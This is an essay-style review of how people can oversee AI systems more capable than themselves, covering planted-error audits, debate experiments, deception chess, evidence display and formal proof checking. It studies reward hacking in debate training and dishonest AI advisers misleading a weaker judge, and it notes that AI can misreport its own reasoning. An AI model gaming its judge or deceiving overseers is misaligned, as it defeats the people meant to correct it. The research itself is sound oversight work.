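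One weakness is that some of the fake images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and estimated that 34% of those at the airport contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners might learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a threat, and their hit rate would then overstate how well they detect real threats.

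In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound experiment, Neely (2026) proposes the same method for AI. An organisation would plant known errors among the AI's outputs, measure how many its reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the AI must defer. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands worked in much the same way and revealed a failure that approval figures alone could not have shown.

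Suppose DocBot is right 99% of the time, and the hospital plants errors in another 4% of the plans its doctors see. A doctor then sees about five wrong plans in every hundred instead of one, and knows that someone will count how many she catches. Even if she believes DocBot is much better than she is, she can still expect to find errors and has a reason to look for them.

But planted errors could also make the doctor reject too many of DocBot's plans. In the eye-movement research, people who were shown more targets caught more but also raised more false alarms. A false alarm at an airport usually leads to a bag search, whereas a doctor who wrongly rejects DocBot's plan may give the patient a worse one.

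Suppose planted errors lead her to catch 70% of DocBot's real errors instead of 50%, and to reject 4% of its correct plans instead of 2%. In 1,000 real plans, she would catch 7 of the 10 errors and reject about 40 correct plans. If she replaced all 47 rejected plans with her own, the ward would be less safe than if she had approved everything. If each rejection led to a blood test or a second opinion instead, the hospital would pay for 47 extra checks and have a chance to correct 7 errors.

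The hospital would also have to make sure no planted plan reached a patient, even if the doctor approved it. And the errors would have to resemble those DocBot makes. The hospital could use DocBot's past mistakes, but it knows only the ones that somebody discovered, which may be the easiest to spot. If a doctor catches 25 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 64%, so the results would be more informative about a whole department than about one person.

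### Practice, breaks and permission to disagree

A reviewer needs skill as well as attention. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need regular computer-based training to maintain their detection skills, and international rules require it. The FAA encourages pilots to fly by hand for a similar reason.

Doctors who practise on real patients without a superior AI expose those patients to more errors. If doctors are right 80% of the time and DocBot 90%, they will make about ten extra errors for every 100 patients they diagnose without it. Past cases with known outcomes are better for practice, because doctors can make mistakes on them safely and learn the right answer immediately. Some of these cases should be unexpected, as the pilots' trouble with unfamiliar instrument failures suggests.

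Rotation deals with boredom and fatigue. The EU lets screeners inspect baggage images for only 20 minutes at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes during a session. Many airports would find longer sessions more practical. A break helps a reviewer pay attention, but it won't change her mind if she believes that checking DocBot is pointless.

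Protecting reviewers who disagree with an AI is important when they fear a manager or a lawsuit, as some Polish employment advisers feared their supervisors. A hospital could let doctors question DocBot without a written justification, and leave their disagreements out of appraisals. This would help doctors voice doubts they already have, but it wouldn't make them notice new problems. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had no manager to fear, and most still didn't report that the system had got worse. Asking them directly tripled the number who did, although a leading question may have persuaded some of them. Asking every doctor each week whether DocBot seems different would take very little effort.

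### What still works when the AI is better

When a reviewer rightly believes that the AI is better than she is, the more promising designs give her another reason to check its work, direct her to the cases where she can help, or use her judgement as data without letting it replace the AI's. Urging her to doubt the AI will not help much.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | Use when the AI is better |
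|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Caught more errors in one experiment, fewer in another | A full human judgement on every case | Mostly for tracking disagreements |
| Warnings | Inconsistent results in three experiments | Almost none | Small, if the warning is honest |
| Reliability figures for similar cases | A small gain in one experiment | Good records of past outcomes | High, if the AI has known weak spots |
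| Separate roles | Indirect evidence from radiology | Reorganising the work and auditing the AI | High, if the audits are good |
| Planted errors | Long use at airports, mainly as a measurement | Making realistic errors and removing them safely | High, if a rejection leads to another check |
| Practice and rotation | Good for practice, thin for 20-minute limits | Staff time | Supports the other remedies |
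| Protected disagreement | No direct trial | Little money, but managers must accept delays | High for reporting faults, low for single cases |

Reviewers have limited time to divide among these remedies. Suppose the doctors on the DocBot ward spend about 83 hours a month reviewing 1,000 plans for five minutes each. They could instead spend 33 hours reviewing the 100 plans for rare diseases for 20 minutes each, and use the other 50 hours to compare 100 past plans with the patients' outcomes, at half an hour per plan. Nobody would then review most plans for common infections before treatment, which might alarm patients who expect a doctor to approve every plan. But DocBot is right about 99% of those plans, so a five-minute review by a doctor who is right 80% of the time was probably not protecting these patients.

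## Can people oversee a system they accept is cleverer than they are?

People already oversee experts who know far more than they do. Jurors choose between the claims of rival scientists, company directors dismiss chief executives who understand the business better, and patients turn down operations their surgeons recommend. Overseers therefore don't need better judgement than the people they oversee. Each arrangement relies on something other than the overseer's expertise, and some of these substitutes would work better for AI than others.

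### How jurors choose between experts

In a trial, each side can call its own experts and question the other side's. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another when she can't judge the disputed question herself. He lists five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Problem in court | Problem with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A well-coached witness can sound better informed | A model can argue fluently for either side |
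| Agreement from other experts | They may all rely on the same source | Similar models make similar mistakes |
| Ratings and qualifications | The juror has to trust whoever awarded them | Good test results may not carry over to real work |
| Interests and biases | Each side usually pays its own expert | Training may have given the model a slant that nobody intended |
| Track records | Jurors can't look them up during the trial | Records may not cover new kinds of case |

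A juror may not know whether two experts' claims about DNA are true, but she can notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first has greater expertise.

He also shows that agreement between experts can be worth less than it seems. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and then Y agrees. By Bayes' rule, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by:

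P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

If Y always repeats what X says, both probabilities are 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing, even if Y is as reliable as X. If a second AI agrees with DocBot in 95% of the cases where DocBot is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that DocBot is right by only about 1.6. If it agreed in just 10% of the cases where DocBot is wrong, its agreement would multiply those odds by 9.5. A hospital that wants a second opinion on DocBot should therefore look for one that is accurate and also makes different mistakes.

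Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A hospital has the same kind of reason to want accuracy figures from someone other than DocBot's maker.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence novices have of who is an expert. In 2000, only an expert could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. A hospital could compare thousands of DocBot's diagnoses with later tests, which would make DocBot's record much easier to check than most expert witnesses'. Track records wouldn't help with questions that nobody ever settles, such as whether a prison sentence was fair.

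*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, is more pessimistic about whether novices can reach well-justified judgements when experts disagree. Jurors also have biases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and the courts, lists experiments that found hindsight bias and undue influence from irrelevant numbers, though in professional judges as well as jurors. In American federal trials, however, the judge first decides whether an expert's method is sound enough for the jury to hear about it. A regulator could similarly keep untested AI systems away from the people who would have to judge their advice.

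### Directors, ministers and patients

A juror usually hears an expert once, but a board of directors can watch a chief executive for years. The directors compare results with plans, hire outside auditors to check the accounts, and can dismiss the chief executive even if none of them could do the job.

These methods could carry over to AI, but they can fail. Auditors need to be independent. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. An AI that audits DocBot might also lack independence if the same company trained both. The power to dismiss someone fails when the organisation can't manage without them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A hospital whose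 doctors had lost their diagnostic skills might find it just as hard to switch off DocBot.

The threat of dismissal also gives an executive a reason to do well. A contract that the hospital can cancel gives DocBot's maker a similar reason, but it may not make DocBot itself more careful.

Government ministers depend on officials who know more than they do and who often choose which options to show them. Ministers can get round this by asking outsiders. Since 2010 the British government has used economic forecasts from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility instead of the Treasury's own. If a British department's most senior official thinks a minister's spending plan is poor value for money, the official can also ask for a written direction to proceed. The minister can still go ahead, but takes responsibility for the decision, and the government normally publishes the direction. A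 hospital could adapt this by automatically saving DocBot's advice whenever a doctor overrules it, so that auditors could later check which was right.

A patient can't check her surgeon's technique, but she knows what she wants from the operation and can weigh that against the risks if she is told them. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. A patient can also get a second opinion or refuse the operation. DocBot could list the risks of a treatment as well as a surgeon could. But if she asked why it recommended that treatment, she would have less reason to believe its answer than a surgeon's, since AI systems can give confident but incorrect accounts of their own reasoning.

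### The right to decide

A patient has the right to refuse surgery because it is her body, even if the surgeon's judgment is better than hers. Who is entitled to decide is a separate question from who is more likely to be right.

Lange's case for oversight rests on accuracy. He wants people to keep weighing their own reasons in case the AI has missed something, so his case weakens as AI misses less. A case based on authority does not weaken in this way, because people have to live with what the system does however good its judgement becomes. On this view, they are entitled to choose its goals and to stop it.

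Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) add in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That seems too strong, since people are often wrong about what will make them happy. But because people also change their minds and face new situations, even a system that predicted their preferences very well would need to keep consulting them.

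Where the AI is better, though, human authority could lead to deaths or financial losses. On the DocBot ward, where doctors are right 80% of the time and DocBot 90%, patients would be worse off if doctors overruled it at every disagreement. Unlike a patient who refuses surgery and risks her own life, a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis risks someone else's, and a minister who ignores good advice can harm millions of people.

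One reply is that people can choose the goals without reducing accuracy, since DocBot can still make all the predictions and leave patients to choose the treatment that suits them.

Letting people stop a system also adds few errors compared with letting them overrule each answer. If the ward diagnoses 1,000 patients a month and someone halts DocBot for a day when nothing is wrong, the doctors diagnose about 33 patients without it and make about three extra errors. If a bad software update cut DocBot's accuracy from 90% to 60%, it would make 400 errors in a month, while the doctors alone would make 200. Stopping it immediately would prevent about 200 errors, the same number that 60 needless one-day halts would cause.

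People might also accept some extra errors to keep a say in decisions. Voters choose governments even though a panel of experts might choose better ones, partly because voters can then remove a government that stops serving them. This argument is weaker when the errors harm a patient who never agreed to the risk.

I think the objection succeeds against a general right to overrule individual answers, but not against the right to choose goals or stop the system. Aviation already separates these rights. Pilots must normally obey a TCAS collision warning, but regulators can change that rule or require a different system.

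### AI advisers that argue with each other

Courts get help from rival experts, and AI systems could fill that role too. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. For example, a patient who can't read a scan could still follow a debate about it if the disagreement narrowed to whether the same shadow appeared on last year's scan.

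*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) ran similar experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and balanced the groups so that about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic.

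| Share of correct judgements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then group votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the COVID-19 study, only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Debate did better in both studies, but many people still reached the wrong conclusion after it. The single advisers had to argue for a falsehood about half the time, so an AI that was free to give its honest answer might well have been right more often than the people who judged the debates. Debate is therefore most useful when the overseer can't assume the AI is honest.

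A weaker AI is not a safe substitute for the human judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate may also help less as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games in which debate worked best at a given ability gap, but every method worked less well as the system being overseen got stronger.

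In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the advisers change their minds instead of defending fixed positions. The advisers looked for the point their disagreement depended on and tried to settle it. Weaker AI judges then got 62.1% of expert-level questions right, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But the researchers assumed that the advisers were honest. The judge nearly always accepts an answer the advisers agree on, so it has little chance of catching them when both are wrong.

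Critics can also help while developers are training an AI. If the AI learns from the scores of a weaker AI judge, it may learn to get high scores for wrong answers, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model this way on mathematics problems, with and without a critic that argued against its solutions. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. The researchers had to limit the critiques' length because the critic otherwise learned to win almost every time by writing more.

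### When some of the advisers lie

*Deception Chess* describes the first of a few informal games that tested whether a weak player could benefit from stronger advisers when some of them were lying. The player faced a chess computer with help from three advisers, one who wanted him to win and two who secretly wanted him to lose.

In the second game, the player was new to chess, while his advisers were all rated about 1900 and the computer no higher than 1400. On move 22, a dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible mistake, but the player was short of time and took the rook. The computer captured his queen on the next move and won 12 moves later. The player said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who suggested the capture was lying.

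The advisers found it hard to explain their reasons, because the player couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead. They had to appeal to general principles, which the liars could do just as well. Debate could fail in the same way if the judge knew too little to follow the deciding point.

But one loss is almost no evidence of how often this would happen. The player also misunderstood chess notation and didn't realise that there were two liars. There was no matching game with only honest advisers. If lying advisers cut a player's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, researchers would need roughly 90 games with liars and 90 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

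### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Advice can also mislead people when nobody is lying, and its form matters. Jain and colleagues asked people to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. An AI fact-checker with web search was right about 87.7% of them, while the majority votes of people working without it were right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

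The researchers then tried different ways of helping people with the 280 difficult sentences. Some people saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, not its verdict. When that verdict was right, they got 79.3% of the sentences right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they got 64.0% right, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did them no detectable harm.

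Other people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They were 86% accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, despite several warnings that it could mislead them. Showing two opposing arguments, much like a one-round debate, made no detectable difference in either case. Evidence alone worked best overall, and using it to help people with the difficult sentences raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

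The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first. Showing people the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing whether its reviewers still benefit from the help.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, dividing the work between people and the AI based on the AI's confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. That confidence was a poor guide to the AI's mistakes.

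### Breaking a task into parts

A weaker judge may be able to check a long report one claim at a time, even if she couldn't assess the whole. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this on questions where an AI had low confidence. The AI divided each question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the others for a person. Compared with people who had no help, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required a search, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very hard academic questions. Each figure comes from about 30 questions or fewer, so these are rough estimates.

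Performance at detecting deception did not improve. The researchers suggest that the parts were about the topic of a conversation, not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. Someone could confirm every fact in a misleading report and still miss what it left out.

Shi and colleagues tried a similar method on AI safety questions. On one set, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. With this help, they recognised 84.9% of detailed unsafe plans for an AI agent, compared with 89.7% without it, but they got better at recognising safe ones. Dividing up the task doesn't keep a person's judgement independent if the AI does most of the parts.

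### Checking a proof without understanding it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do.

Mathematicians can check entire proofs in a similar way. They write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. The check doesn't depend on understanding why the proof works or on whether a professor or an AI wrote it. The program would reject a step with a sign error like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts.

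This kind of checking can give more certainty than expert review. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it in formal languages, and by 2014 computers had checked every step.

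People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Lean's main mathematical library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so someone who didn't know this could misread a theorem that involves division. Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof, but it requires some understanding.

A weak judge can also test a stronger one by asking questions. Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend tells you that two balls that look identical to you are different colours. You hide them behind your back, decide at random whether to swap them, then show them to her again and ask whether you did. If you repeat this 20 times and she can't see a difference, she will have to guess, and will get every answer right only about once in a million. If she does get them all right, you can be almost certain that she is telling the truth, even though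 you can't see the colours yourself.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to people who check claims made by a language model. The method's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim even when done correctly, and how often the person makes an error in carrying it out. If those rates were 20% and 10%, a false claim would pass a single check at most 30% of the time, and five independent checks at most about one time in 400. But the checks might not be independent, since someone who misunderstands the claim could make the same mistake every time.

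Nobody can prove a diagnosis in Lean, because diagnoses don't follow from axioms. But a nurse who couldn't have written DocBot's treatment plan can still check whether it includes a drug the patient is allergic to.
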